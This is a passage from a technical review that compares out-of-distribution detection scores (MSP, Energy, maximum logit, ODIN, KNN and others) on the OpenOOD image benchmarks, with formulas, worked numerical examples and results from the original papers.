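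The standard training recipe in OpenOOD happens to restrict these constants severely. The derivative of the loss with respect to $z_i$ is $p_i - 1$ for the correct class and $p_i$ for every other class. These derivatives add up to zero, so the loss gradient doesn't change the sum of the last-layer weights over all the classes. Weight decay shrinks that sum, which should end up below a thousandth of its starting size with the recipe's learning rate, momentum and 39,000 steps. The logits of any image, ID or OOD, should then average close to zero.

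A classifier like this could not produce both A and B, whose logits average 6.7 and 2.7. Subtracting each one's mean turns both into (3.3, −1.7, −1.7). The shift in the example illustrates the algebra correctly, but in the benchmark's own classifiers MSP and Energy must disagree mainly because of how the logits are spread over the classes.

In *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, the maximum logit and Energy tended to do best across nine common OOD and open-set test sets. The paper attributes this to the length of the penultimate feature vector, which the last layer multiplies by its weights to get the logits. The vector was longer for ID images than for OOD images. MSP also depends on this length, although the paper classes it as insensitive. Adding a constant to every logit leaves the softmax unchanged, but scaling the logits generally changes it. For example,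 doubling the logits (6, 1, 1) to (12, 2, 2) raises MSP from 0.987 to 0.9999. MSP barely changes when two classes tie for the largest logit, so doubling (7, 7, 1) leaves it at about one half.

### Which images each score should miss

The differences are easier to see with ten classes and logits that average zero, as they should in the benchmark's classifiers. The images and numbers below are invented:

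| Image | Group | Logits | MSP | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat that looks a little like a dog | ID | cat 10, dog 8, others −2.25 | 0.881 | 10.13 |
| Small, distant bird | ID | bird 6, others −0.67 | 0.989 | 6.01 |
| Bus | OOD | automobile 8, truck 8, others −2 | 0.500 | 8.69 |
| Mossy surface | OOD | frog 5, others −0.56 | 0.966 | 5.03 |

Both scores order three of the four ID–OOD pairs correctly, for an AUROC of 75%, but each misorders a different pair. MSP ranks the mossy surface above the cat because the surface weakly resembles a frog and resembles no other known class, and MSP is high when one logit is well above the rest. Energy ranks the bus above the distant bird because the bus has strong features of two known classes.

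MSP should therefore miss OOD images that offer weak evidence for one class and even less for the rest, and wrongly flag ID images that fall between two known classes. Energy should miss OOD images that combine strong features of several known classes, and wrongly flag ID images that are faint or unusual, even when their class is clear. The maximum logit ranks these four images in the same order as Energy.

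Neither MSP nor Energy helps detect an OOD image that strongly resembles a single known class. An image of a leopard, one of the CIFAR-100 classes, might produce a logit of 10 for cat and low logits for everything else. Both scores would rank it above most ID images. Near-OOD datasets show individual animals and vehicles, so they probably contain more such images than far-OOD datasets do. They should also contain more images like the bus, which would reduce any advantage Energy has over MSP.

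Some researchers object that any score computed from a classifier's outputs measures uncertainty about the label, which is the wrong quantity for detecting out-of-distribution inputs. This objection applies to both MSP and Energy, so the choice between them does not depend on it.

### MSP in its original experiments

Hendrycks and Gimpel tested MSP on CIFAR with a wide residual network, a variant of the ResNet with more channels in each layer. It misclassified 4.96% of the CIFAR-10 test images and 20.7% of the CIFAR-100 test images. The OOD images were photographs from SUN, a collection of 397 kinds of scene, and random noise:

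| Classifier | OOD images | AUROC of MSP | Mean confidence on OOD images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | scenes | 95% | 72% |
| CIFAR-10 | noise | 97% | 77% |
| CIFAR-100 | scenes | 91% | 56% |
| CIFAR-100 | noise | 88% | 77% |

The CIFAR-10 classifier was more confident on noise than on scenes, but MSP separated noise from CIFAR-10 images slightly better than it separated scenes from them. Noise images look alike, so they probably got similar confidence, just below that of most CIFAR-10 images. Confidence on scenes probably varied more, with some scenes scoring above many CIFAR-10 images.

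These were all easy tests by OpenOOD's standards. The benchmark classes scenes as far-OOD and does not include noise. Hendrycks and Gimpel did not test the CIFAR classifiers on OOD photographs of individual objects, but their text experiments included a harder case. For a model trained to label the parts of speech in newspaper articles, MSP had an AUROC of 80% on words from tweets but only 61% on words from weblogs, whose style is closer to that of newspapers.

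In the paper, MSP was also used to find images that the classifier had mislabeled. It separated correct from incorrect labels with an AUROC of 93% on CIFAR-10 and 87% on CIFAR-100. This makes MSP useful as a general warning that something may be wrong, but the same sensitivity to errors is a drawback in OOD detection, because misclassified images still count as ID.

### The maximum logit and the number of classes

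Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues developed the maximum logit score to address a problem with MSP that hardly appears on CIFAR-10. ImageNet-1K has many classes that look alike, such as breeds of dog. A clear photograph of a dog can have high logits for several breeds, and the softmax then divides the probability between them, so MSP is low even though the image is in-distribution. The maximum logit stays high no matter how many other breeds also have high logits.

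Their results fit this explanation. On CIFAR-10, the maximum logit raised the average AUROC only from 90.08% to 90.22%. With a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet-1K, it raised AUROC from 80% to 87% on textures and from 75% to 77% on scenes. With a ResNet-50 trained on the 365 scene classes of Places365, the average AUROC rose from 76.0% to 85.8%.

Much of that last gain came from computer-generated blobs, where AUROC rose from 72% to 98%. Without them, the average gain is about 6 points instead of 10. AUROC rose only from 61% to 64% on the hardest test, which used photographs from 69 other scene categories and was the closest to near-OOD.

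A small difference between MSP and the maximum logit on CIFAR-10 is therefore weak evidence of how they compare for classifiers with many similar classes. CIFAR-100 is an intermediate case. It has some similar classes, such as several kinds of tree, and far fewer training images per class than CIFAR-10, so its classifiers should split probability between classes on ID images more often.

### Energy in its original experiments

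Liu and colleagues tested Energy with a WideResNet, the same family of networks that Hendrycks and Gimpel used. Their headline result was that Energy reduced the average FPR@95 on CIFAR-10 from 51.04% to 33.01%. They treated ID images as positive, so these are shares of OOD images accepted. AUROC improved much less, from 90.90% to 91.88%. These averages cover six OOD datasets, of which OpenOOD v1.5 uses three:

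| OOD dataset | In OpenOOD v1.5 | FPR@95, MSP | FPR@95, Energy | AUROC, MSP | AUROC, Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textures | yes | 59.28% | 52.79% | 88.50% | 85.22% |
| SVHN | yes | 48.49% | 35.59% | 91.89% | 90.96% |
| Places365 | yes | 59.48% | 40.14% | 88.20% | 89.89% |
| LSUN-Crop | no | 30.80% | 8.26% | 95.65% | 98.35% |
| LSUN-Resize | no | 52.15% | 27.58% | 91.37% | 94.24% |
| iSUN | no | 56.03% | 33.68% | 89.83% | 92.62% |

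LSUN and iSUN are collections of scenes. LSUN-Resize is the LSUN-R set that Zhang and colleagues exclude for its artefacts.

Energy's average gain in AUROC over MSP on CIFAR-10 comes entirely from the three datasets that OpenOOD leaves out, where Energy averages 95.1% and MSP 92.3%. On the three datasets that are also in OpenOOD, Energy averages 88.7% and MSP 89.5%. Energy has the lower FPR@95 on all six, but the average reduction is 13 points on the three OpenOOD datasets and 23 points on the others.

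Textures is the most informative case because FPR@95 and AUROC rank MSP and Energy differently. Energy accepts fewer texture images than MSP when the threshold admits 95% of ID images, but its AUROC is 3 points lower. This gap is too large to come only from thresholds that admit more than 95%, so Energy must accept more texture images than MSP at some stricter thresholds. Some textures apparently produce larger logits than many CIFAR-10 images. An FPR@95 from this experiment therefore does not predict the AUROC ranking in OpenOOD, even on the same OOD images.

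Energy did better on CIFAR-100, where it raised the average AUROC from 75.53% to 79.56% and improved it on every dataset. The gain was 2.4 points on the three OpenOOD datasets, compared with about 4 points overall. Much of that difference comes from LSUN-Crop, where AUROC rose by almost 10 points.

The six datasets include neither MNIST nor any near-OOD images. Liu and colleagues did test the CIFAR-10 classifier on CIFAR-100 images in a separate comparison with generative models. Energy had an AUROC of 87%, but they did not report MSP for the same network, so the original paper gave no reason to expect Energy to beat MSP on near-OOD data.

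These results come from one pretrained network per ID dataset. In OpenOOD v1.5, Energy's far-OOD AUROC on CIFAR-10 has a standard deviation of 0.92 points across three training runs, about as large as the average gain in the original CIFAR-10 experiment. That AUROC gain could therefore be partly due to chance, but an 18-point drop in FPR@95 is much harder to explain that way.

Liu and colleagues also used energy to retrain the classifier, lowering the energy of ID images and raising that of outlier images. This reduced the average FPR@95 on CIFAR-10 to 3.32%. This training method is separate from the post-hoc score that OpenOOD calls EBO.

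### Related scores in OpenOOD

Of the other OpenOOD methods that start from the same logits, *temperature scaling* is the closest to MSP. It divides every logit by a constant $T$ before the softmax, with $T$ chosen so that the classifier's confidence on ID validation images matches its accuracy. This never changes the predicted label, but it can change the ranking of images. Suppose one image has a single rival class 0.5 behind the top logit and eight classes far behind, and another has nine rivals that are all 3 behind. At $T = 1$, MSP is 0.62 for the first and 0.69 for the second. At $T = 2$, it is 0.56 for the first and 0.33 for the second, because a higher temperature gives more weight to the many weak rivals. ODIN uses much higher temperatures and also changes the input.

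*KL matching* compares the whole list of softmax probabilities with a typical list for each class. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues made each template $d_k$ by averaging the softmax outputs of all validation images that the classifier assigned to class $k$. The score of a new image is its distance from the closest template,

$$S(x) = \min_k \sum_i p_i \log \frac{p_i}{d_{k,i}}$$

where the sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. An ID image that is usually confused with one particular class can then still match its template. The method needs validation images but no labels for them. It performed about as well as the maximum logit on large datasets, and Hendrycks and colleagues preferred the maximum logit because it is simpler.

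*OpenMax* is older than MSP and comes from open-set recognition. It measures how far an image's logits lie from the average logits of each class. It then uses a Weibull distribution, a standard model for extreme values, to estimate whether that distance is unusually large, lowers the logits of the known classes accordingly, and assigns the difference to an "unknown" class.

*GradNorm* measures how strongly the last layer's weights would have to change to bring the softmax output closer to equal probabilities for all classes. It computes the gradient but does not update the network. For a penultimate feature vector $h$, the size of the gradient, measured as the sum of its absolute values, is

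$$C_{\text{GradNorm}} = \Big(\sum_m |h_m|\Big) \Big(\sum_i \big|p_i - \tfrac{1}{K}\big|\Big)$$

so the score multiplies the feature magnitude by the distance of the softmax output from uniform. ID images should score higher on both. Hendrycks and Gimpel had already tried a divergence from uniform probabilities on its own, and its results were highly correlated with those of MSP. What GradNorm adds is mainly the feature magnitude.

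*ReAct*, *DICE* and *ASH* change the activations or weights used to compute the logits, then usually compute Energy from the result. ReAct caps each penultimate feature at a fixed maximum. If an OOD image has features of 0.5, 0.8 and 9, a cap of 2 reduces the 9 to 2, so that feature can no longer produce a large logit by itself. DICE sets most of the last layer's weights to zero, keeping those that contribute most on ID training images. ASH removes a large share of the activations in a late layer, separately for each image, and simplifies the rest.

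ReAct, DICE and ASH each have a setting to tune, unlike MSP and Energy. *One Model, Many Behaviors* searches percentiles from 70 to 99 for ReAct, 10 to 90 for DICE and 65 to 95 for ASH. A cap or cut that suits one network can remove useful information from another, because their activations are distributed differently.

Researchers continue to propose scores computed from the logits. Djurisic, Liu and Nikolic (2024), in *Logit Scaling for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, rescale each image's logits without using training data. They developed the method because many detectors perform worse when moved to a different network architecture. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) introduces LogitGap, which compares the maximum logit with the remaining logits. On OpenOOD's ImageNet datasets with a ResNet-50, LogitGap had a better overall average than MSP,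 the maximum logit, KL matching, ODIN, Energy and GradNorm.

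## ODIN: temperature and a gradient step on the input

ODIN uses the same softmax confidence as MSP, but raises the temperature and slightly alters the image before scoring it. Liang and colleagues reported large gains over MSP in 2017, but on OpenOOD's CIFAR-10 benchmark, ODIN's near-OOD AUROC is 82.87%, about 5 points below MSP. The change to the image accounts for nearly all of that gap.

### The algorithm

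To score an image $x$, ODIN takes five steps:

1. The network computes the logits of $x$, and the largest one gives the predicted class $\hat{y}$.
2. The softmax, applied to the logits divided by a temperature $T$, gives the probability $p_{\hat{y}}(x;T)$.
3. Backpropagation finds the gradient of $\log p_{\hat{y}}$ with respect to every pixel value.
4. Each pixel value moves by a small amount $\varepsilon$ in whichever direction raises $\log p_{\hat{y}}$.
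5. The network processes the altered image $\tilde{x}$, and its largest softmax probability at temperature $T$ is the score.

The fourth step can be written as

$$\tilde{x} = x + \varepsilon \,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x \log p_{\hat{y}}(x;T)\big)$$

Liang and colleagues took the idea for the gradient step from adversarial attacks, which change pixels in the opposite direction to lower a network's confidence in the correct label. ODIN still takes the predicted label from the original image.

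The original *ODIN* code uses a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (full brightness) for $\varepsilon$. A typical value of 0.0014 is about a third of one brightness level in an 8-bit image. The change is too small to see, but it affects all 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR image at once.

ODIN needs two forward passes and one backward pass, according to PyTorch-OOD's *Source code for pytorch_ood.detector.odin*. A backward pass takes at least as long as a forward pass, so ODIN takes roughly three to four times as long as MSP.

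### What the temperature does

When $T$ is much larger than the logits, $e^{z/T}$ is close to $1 + z/T$, and the softmax probability of the top class simplifies to

$$p_{\hat{y}} \approx \frac{1}{K}\left(1 + \frac{z_{\max} - \bar{z}}{T}\right)$$

where $\bar{z}$ is the mean of all $K$ logits. Without the change to the image, ODIN at high temperature therefore ranks images almost exactly by the maximum logit minus the mean logit. For the logits (10, 5, 5), the difference is 3.33, and at $T = 1000$ the probability is 0.3344. For (7, 7, 1), the difference is 2 and the probability is 0.3340. All the scores lie just above $1/K$, but AUROC depends only on their order.

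Without the gradient step, ODIN at $T = 1$ is the same as MSP. At high temperature, it should rank images in nearly the same order as the maximum logit does, because the logits of any image in OpenOOD's standard classifiers should average close to zero.

Liang and colleagues explain the benefit of a high temperature by the next term in the expansion:

$$\log p_{\hat{y}} \approx -\log K + \frac{z_{\max} - \bar{z}}{T} - \frac{\operatorname{Var}(z)}{2T^2}$$

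The variance of the logits lowers the score, and Liang et al. found that this variance tends to be larger for ID images than for OOD images with the same margin. A dog photograph, for example, gets a fairly high logit for cat and a very low one for truck. Raising $T$ makes the variance term negligible, so this spread no longer lowers the photograph's score. In their experiments the benefit levelled off above about $T = 100$, and they proved that the error rate approaches a constant as $T$ grows.

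### What the gradient step does

Each pixel value moves in the direction that raises the log-probability, so to first order every pixel adds a positive amount. The total is

$$\log p_{\hat{y}}(\tilde{x};T) \approx \log p_{\hat{y}}(x;T) + \varepsilon\, \big\|\nabla_x \log p_{\hat{y}}(x;T)\big\|_1$$

where the L1 norm $\|\cdot\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient. The step raises the score of every image, ID or OOD, so it improves detection only if ID images tend to have larger gradients.

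At high temperature, the formula applies directly to the margin $M = z_{\max} - \bar{z}$, which rises by about $\varepsilon \|\nabla_x M\|_1$. In an invented example, an ID image has a margin of 8 and a gradient norm of 1,500, while an OOD image has a margin of 8.5 and a norm of 500. With $\varepsilon = 0.0014$, the margins become 10.1 and 9.2, so the ID image now correctly has the larger one. If the two norms were swapped, the margins would become 8.7 and 10.6, and the OOD image's lead would grow from 0.5 to 1.9.

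Liang and colleagues measured these norms for a CIFAR-10 classifier and found them larger for CIFAR-10 images than for most of their OOD images. This was also true among images with equal softmax scores.

The temperature also affects the step. At $T = 1$, the gradient is

$$\nabla_x \log p_{\hat{y}} = \sum_{i \neq \hat{y}} p_i \,(\nabla_x z_{\hat{y}} - \nabla_x z_i)$$

and the weights $p_i$ add up to $1 - p_{\hat{y}}$. If the logits of two images are equally sensitive to their pixels, an image with 99.9% confidence gets only about a hundredth of the boost of an image with 90% confidence. This works against ID images, which usually have the higher confidence. At high temperature all the weights are close to $1/K$, and the problem disappears.

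### The original experiments

Liang and colleagues tested ODIN on two architectures, a 100-layer DenseNet (in which each layer receives the outputs of many earlier layers) and a 28-layer Wide ResNet. Their headline result was for a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, with patches cropped from Tiny ImageNet as OOD images. At a threshold that accepts 95% of ID images, MSP accepted 34.7% of the patches and ODIN 4.3%. The AUROCs show how much the gain depends on the network and the test images:

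| ID dataset | OOD images | DenseNet, MSP → ODIN | Wide ResNet, MSP → ODIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet, cropped | 95.3% → 99.1% | 92.9% → 94.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet, resized | 94.1% → 98.5% | 91.0% → 92.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 89.0% → 89.8% | – |
| CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet, cropped | 83.0% → 97.1% | 82.0% → 90.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet, resized | 70.4% → 90.7% | 72.2% → 84.0% |
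| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 76.1% → 76.7% | – |

ODIN gained less than a point with one CIFAR dataset as ID and the other as OOD. Liang and colleagues also trained networks on 80 of the CIFAR-100 classes and used the other 20 as OOD, and ODIN gained 1.2 or 1.3 points on each of three networks. So the original paper contained evidence that ODIN adds little on near-OOD images, though most of these results are in its appendices.

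The ODIN paper searched temperatures from 1 to 1,000 and values of $\varepsilon$ from 0 to 0.004. It tuned separately for each OOD dataset, so one classifier ended up with several values of $\varepsilon$. *Generalized ODIN* (2020) points this out and proposes a search that uses no OOD images.

For OOD photographs from other datasets, the best temperature $T$ was always 1,000, but the best step size $\varepsilon$ varied. With CIFAR-10 as ID, it was 0.0014 for the DenseNet on four of the five photograph sets, and between 0 and 0.0011 for the Wide ResNet. With CIFAR-100 as ID, it was larger, from 0.0018 to 0.0038. For the 20 held-out CIFAR-100 classes, the search gave $T = 1$ and an $\varepsilon$ of 0.0002 or less, which makes ODIN almost the same as MSP.

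Liang and colleagues also tuned ODIN on one OOD dataset and tested it on another. With the Wide ResNet and resized Tiny ImageNet as the test set, ODIN accepted 25.5% of OOD images after tuning on the same dataset and between 25.5% and 32.9% after tuning on others, while MSP accepted 45.6%. ODIN therefore kept most of its improvement over MSP when tuned on a different dataset. But the seven datasets in this test did not include CIFAR-100 or any other dataset as similar to the ID images.

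### Artefacts in the early test images

Liang and colleagues made 32 × 32 test images from Tiny ImageNet and LSUN by either cropping a random patch or shrinking the whole picture. Both methods gave detectors cues other than an unfamiliar class.

A cropped patch often shows only a fragment of an object or a background. Liang and colleagues measured the statistical distance between each OOD dataset and CIFAR-100. It was 0.41 to 0.43 for the cropped sets and 0.09 to 0.12 for the resized ones.

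The resized images look more like CIFAR images, but shrinking them left visible artefacts. A program that shrinks a photograph without averaging neighbouring pixels produces jagged edges and speckle, which a network can respond to regardless of what the photograph shows. Zhang and colleagues left the resized versions of LSUN and Tiny ImageNet out of OpenOOD because such artefacts make detection trivial. The near-OOD group does include Tiny ImageNet, but in a version prepared for OpenOOD.

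### Settings in OpenOOD and other software

OpenOOD's search tries only two values of $\varepsilon$, 0.0014 and 0.0028, according to *Image-based Outlier Synthesis With Training Data* (2026). These are the recommended values in the original code for the DenseNet on most OOD sets, 0.0014 for CIFAR-10 and 0.0028 for CIFAR-100. The best value depends on the model, according to the same code, and its recommended steps for the Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 are smaller for every set of photographs. OpenOOD's classifier is a ResNet-18, which is closer in design to the Wide ResNet than to the DenseNet.

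OpenOOD's list of step sizes does not include zero, so the search cannot turn the step off even if it does harm. *Training Confidence-calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples* (2017) includes zero in its search, and the Detectors library uses zero by default. PyTorch-OOD defaults to 0.05, about 36 times OpenOOD's smaller value. Two papers that report "ODIN" with default settings may therefore have run quite different methods.

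### Why ODIN does poorly on OpenOOD's CIFAR-10 benchmark

*Image-based Outlier Synthesis With Training Data* includes an experiment that comes close to isolating the gradient step. Its variant, I-ODIN, changes only the one colour value with the largest gradient and leaves the other 3,071 alone. That amounts to removing the step almost completely. The table gives AUROCs on CIFAR-10 for ODIN and I-ODIN, along with MSP and the maximum logit, which are roughly what ODIN becomes without the step at $T = 1$ and at very high $T$:

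| OOD dataset | MSP | Maximum logit | I-ODIN | ODIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 87.19% | 86.31% | 86.87% | 82.18% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 88.87% | 88.72% | 88.96% | 83.55% |
| MNIST | 92.63% | 94.15% | 93.45% | 95.24% |
| SVHN | 91.46% | 91.69% | 91.55% | 84.58% |
| Textures | 89.89% | 89.41% | 89.78% | 86.94% |
| Places365 | 88.92% | 89.14% | 89.16% | 85.07% |

I-ODIN stays within 0.1 points of the range between MSP and the maximum logit on every dataset, as expected if the step is nearly zero. The full step lowers AUROC on five of the six datasets. It also makes the near-OOD result vary more across the three networks, with a standard deviation of 1.85 points, compared with 0.17 for I-ODIN.

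The small grid is therefore the best-supported reason why ODIN falls below MSP. A search that included a step of zero should have reached a near-OOD AUROC of about 88%, which would have brought ODIN only level with MSP. A small positive step, such as the 0.0004 to 0.0011 that suited the Wide ResNets on most photographs, might do better than zero on the ResNet-18, but that is conjecture.

**Tuning without test images** explains much less. OpenOOD tunes on held-out Tiny ImageNet classes, and on the Tiny ImageNet test images the full step lowers the score by 5.4 points. A loss that large would have shown up clearly on the validation images, so searching a better list of settings would have helped more than using the test data. Tuning on each test dataset would not reproduce the 2017 gains either. Even choosing the better of ODIN and I-ODIN for each dataset after seeing the results gives only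 87.9% on near-OOD and 91.4% on far-OOD, about the same as MSP and Energy.

The training recipe could affect ODIN's performance because it shapes the gradients ODIN uses. In the original experiments, ODIN gained 4.4 points on resized Tiny ImageNet with the DenseNet but only 1.1 with the Wide ResNet. The two networks differed in both architecture and training schedule, so either or both could explain the gap. *Learning ODIN* (Jevnisek and Avidan, 2022) introduces a training loss that encourages the behaviour ODIN relies on, which suggests that ordinary training does not guarantee it. Any effect of the recipe on ODIN's results with OpenOOD's ResNet-18 remains conjecture.

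The iSUN result counts against blaming the classifier alone. Liang and colleagues also shrank iSUN's scenes to 32 × 32, and on them ODIN reaches 94.63% with the OpenOOD classifiers, ahead of MSP at 92.39% and Energy at 93.32%. ODIN's gain over MSP on iSUN was 1.2 points with the original Wide ResNet and is 2.2 with the ResNet-18. ODIN thus still works on the kind of image it became known for. Resizing artefacts may be the reason, but iSUN is not one of the two sets that Zhang and colleagues name as faulty.

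The gradient assumption fails on most of the benchmark's OOD images. The step raises every score, so it can lower AUROC only if it raises the scores of many OOD images more than those of the ID images ranked just above them. On near-OOD data, the full step does worse than I-ODIN on all four OpenOOD benchmarks, by 5.1 points on CIFAR-10, 1.2 on CIFAR-100 and over 2 on each of the two ImageNet benchmarks. This is consistent with the idea that OOD images resembling ID images have similar or larger gradients.

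Similarity cannot be the whole explanation, because the largest loss on CIFAR-10 is on SVHN, a far-OOD dataset. The step lowers AUROC on SVHN by 7 points on both CIFAR benchmarks, yet it helps on MNIST, which also consists of digits. MNIST's plain backgrounds may produce small gradients, but the AUROCs alone are not enough to confirm this. GradNorm, which uses the gradient with respect to the last layer's weights, has an AUROC on CIFAR-10 of only 54.90% on near-OOD and 57.55% on far-OOD, which is indirect evidence that gradient size is a poor signal on that benchmark. But ODIN uses the gradient with respect to the pixels, so a direct test would have to compare pixel-gradient norms on the ResNet-18 for each OOD dataset.

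## KNN and other distances in feature space

MSP, Energy and ODIN work from the logits, which carry only part of what the network has computed about an image. On CIFAR-10, the last layer of OpenOOD's ResNet-18 maps 512 penultimate features to ten logits, so at least 502 independent directions in feature space have no effect on the logits. An OOD image can therefore have very unusual features and still produce the same logits as an ordinary dog image. KNN and related methods can detect such an image because they measure distances between feature vectors.

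### The KNN score

The KNN score comes from Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*. Setting it up takes one pass over the training images. For each image, the detector computes the penultimate features $h$, divides them by their length, and stores the result:

$$z = \frac{h}{\lVert h \rVert_2}$$

It treats a test image the same way and measures the Euclidean distance from the image's $z$ to every stored vector. If $z_{(k)}$ is the $k$-th nearest of these, the score is

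$$C_{\text{KNN}} = -r_k, \qquad r_k = \lVert z - z_{(k)} \rVert_2$$

The minus sign gives ID images the higher scores. KNN doesn't use labels, so the neighbours can belong to different classes. An image of a cat that looks a little like a dog gets a low MSP, but KNN should accept it if the training set contains enough cats and dogs like it.

All the normalised vectors have length 1, so the squared distance between two of them depends only on the angle $\theta$ between them:

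$$\lVert z - z' \rVert_2^2 = \lVert z \rVert_2^2 + \lVert z' \rVert_2^2 - 2\, z \cdot z' = 2 - 2\cos\theta$$

KNN therefore ranks images by their $k$-th highest cosine similarity to a training image. The penultimate features of a ResNet-18 are never negative, so the cosine is between 0 and 1 and the distance is between 0 and about 1.41.

A small network with two features and three classes shows how KNN differs from the logit scores. Suppose its last layer has weights (0.5, 0.25), (−0.5, 0.25) and (0, −0.5), and one training image has normalised features (0.8, 0.6).

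| Features | Normalised | Logits | MSP | Energy | Distance to the training image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | (0.6, 0.8) | 2.5, −0.5, −2 | 0.943 | 2.56 | 0.28 |
| (6, 8) | (0.6, 0.8) | 5, −1, −4 | 0.997 | 5.00 | 0.28 |

Doubling an image's features doubles every logit and nearly doubles Energy, but leaves the KNN score unchanged. If a third feature has zero weight in the last layer, images with features (3, 4, 0) and (3, 4, 5) have the same logits, so MSP and Energy give both images the same scores. Their KNN distances to the training image, whose third feature is zero, are 0.28 and 0.80.

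### What normalisation gains and loses

Without normalisation, distances grow with the length of the vectors. Two vectors of length 10 with a cosine similarity of 0.96 are 2.83 apart, while two vectors of length 2 with a similarity of 0.5 are 2 apart. An OOD image with a short feature vector can therefore be closer to a training image whose vector is also short than a typical ID image is to its neighbours. Sun and colleagues observed this pattern in their network, where ID images had longer feature vectors than OOD images.

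In their ablation, normalising the features lowered the average FPR@95 from about 99% to 38%. They treat ID images as positive, so without normalisation the detector accepted nearly every OOD image as ID. The effect was probably this large partly because they trained the ImageNet classifier with *supervised contrastive learning*, which pulls images of the same class together and pushes other images away. That loss compares the directions of vectors and does little to control their lengths.

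KNN cannot use feature length even when it is informative, whereas Energy and the maximum logit benefit when ID images have longer features. However, ID images do not reliably have longer features. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, measured feature lengths in a range of ImageNet classifiers and found that natural OOD photographs often had longer features than ID photographs. Only artificial images such as noise tended to have shorter ones.

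NNGuide multiplies the Energy score by a nearest-neighbour score. In Müller and Hein's tests with ResNet-18 classifiers, it had an average AUROC of 81.06% on CIFAR-100, about the same as KNN alone, but only 63.57% on CIFAR-10, where KNN reached 91.58%.

### The choice of k

With $k = 1$, a single odd training image can make a similarly odd OOD image look in-distribution. A larger $k$ requires several training images nearby, but if $k$ is too large, the score no longer describes the image's surroundings. For example, CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class, so with any $k$ above 500, the neighbors must include images from other classes.

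Sun and colleagues tried ten values of $k$ between 1 and 5,000 and chose 50 for CIFAR-10 and 200 for CIFAR-100. These are 1% and 40% of the training images in a class, so the best $k$ does not simply scale with class size. Müller and Hein list $k = 1000$, the value Sun and colleagues chose for ImageNet, and no separate value for CIFAR. If they used it on CIFAR-100 too, at most half of the neighbours could share a class, yet KNN still beat MSP and Energy there with a ResNet-18. In Sun and colleagues' experiments, averaging the distances to the $k$ nearest images instead of using only the $k$-th made little difference.

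Their theoretical case for the score is that $r_k$ estimates how densely ID images populate a region of feature space. For $n$ stored vectors with $m$ features each, the estimated density is

$$\hat{p}_{\text{in}}(z) = \frac{k}{c\, n\, r_k^{\,m-1}}$$

where $c$ is a constant. A larger distance always means a lower density, so both rank images in the same order. With 512 features the exponent is 511, and a distance only 1% larger lowers the estimate by a factor of about 160.

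From this they prove that thresholding $r_k$ gives the same decisions as an optimal classifier that uses the estimated densities. The proof assumes that OOD images are equally likely to appear anywhere outside the dense ID regions. Near-OOD images fit this assumption poorly because they resemble ID images and should gather close to them. The density estimate is also hard to trust at realistic sizes. Its error bound contains the term $(k/n)^{1/(m-1)}$, which is still 0.99 for $k = 50$, 50,000 training images and 512 features. Real features probably vary in far fewer than 512 independent directions, which would make this term smaller, but the theorem doesn't establish that KNN works on CIFAR, and the evidence for that is experimental.

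### Memory and search time

KNN has to store a feature vector for every training image. For CIFAR, that is 50,000 vectors of 512 numbers each. At four bytes per number, they take up about 100 megabytes, more than twice the size of the ResNet-18. For ImageNet-1K with a ResNet-50, whose vectors have 2,048 numbers, the total is over 10 gigabytes.

The search takes little computation for the amount of data stored. Comparing one test image with all the stored CIFAR vectors takes about 26 million multiplications, roughly a twentieth of what the ResNet-18 needs to process the image. On ImageNet, Sun and colleagues measured 10.31 milliseconds per image for KNN, using a library built for fast nearest-neighbour search, and 7.04 for MSP.

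KNN also works without most of the training vectors. With a random 1% of the ImageNet training images and $k$ reduced from 1,000 to 10, it took as long as MSP, and its average AUROC was 84.59%, compared with 84.37% for the full set. A 1% sample of CIFAR-100 would contain only five images per class, so the same reduction may not work there.

Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues (2026), in *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection*, object that KNN does not reduce the training data to a fixed-size summary, so users must maintain a searchable index and update it whenever the reference data change.

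### KNN's original experiments

Sun and colleagues tested KNN on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, the same architecture that OpenOOD uses. They trained one version with the ordinary cross-entropy loss and another with supervised contrastive learning. The table gives AUROCs:

| OOD dataset | In OpenOOD v1.5 | MSP | Energy | KNN | KNN, contrastive training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | yes | 91.25% | 91.22% | 95.48% | 99.52% |
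| Textures | yes | 88.50% | 89.37% | 94.96% | 98.56% |
| Places365 | yes | 88.64% | 91.02% | 89.93% | 95.36% |
| LSUN-Crop | no | 93.80% | 98.05% | 96.84% | 99.48% |
| iSUN | no | 92.12% | 95.59% | 95.52% | 96.74% |

With ordinary training, KNN leads Energy by an average of 1.5 points. On the three datasets that OpenOOD kept, the lead is 2.9 points, all from SVHN and Textures. These results gave good reason to expect KNN to do well on OpenOOD's far-OOD group for CIFAR-10.

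Contrastive training raised KNN's average AUROC from 94.55% to 97.93%. Some of that gain may come from longer training, since the contrastive network trained for 500 epochs and the ordinary one for 100. The paper's largest claims depend on contrastive networks. On ImageNet, KNN had an average AUROC of 90.91% with contrastive training but 84.37% with ordinary training, below Energy's 86.17%.

Sun and colleagues reported KNN results only with contrastive training when CIFAR-100 was the ID dataset. They also used only contrastive training in their one near-OOD test on CIFAR, where a CIFAR-10 detector accepted 38.83% of CIFAR-100 images at the usual threshold, which accepts 95% of CIFAR-10 images. OpenOOD computes KNN on networks trained with cross-entropy, so its CIFAR-100 and near-OOD results cover settings that the original paper did not report.

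### Mahalanobis distance

Kimin Lee and colleagues introduced an older and more compact method in 2018, which OpenOOD labels MDS. It summarises the training features by one mean vector $\mu_c$ per class and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$ that all the classes share:

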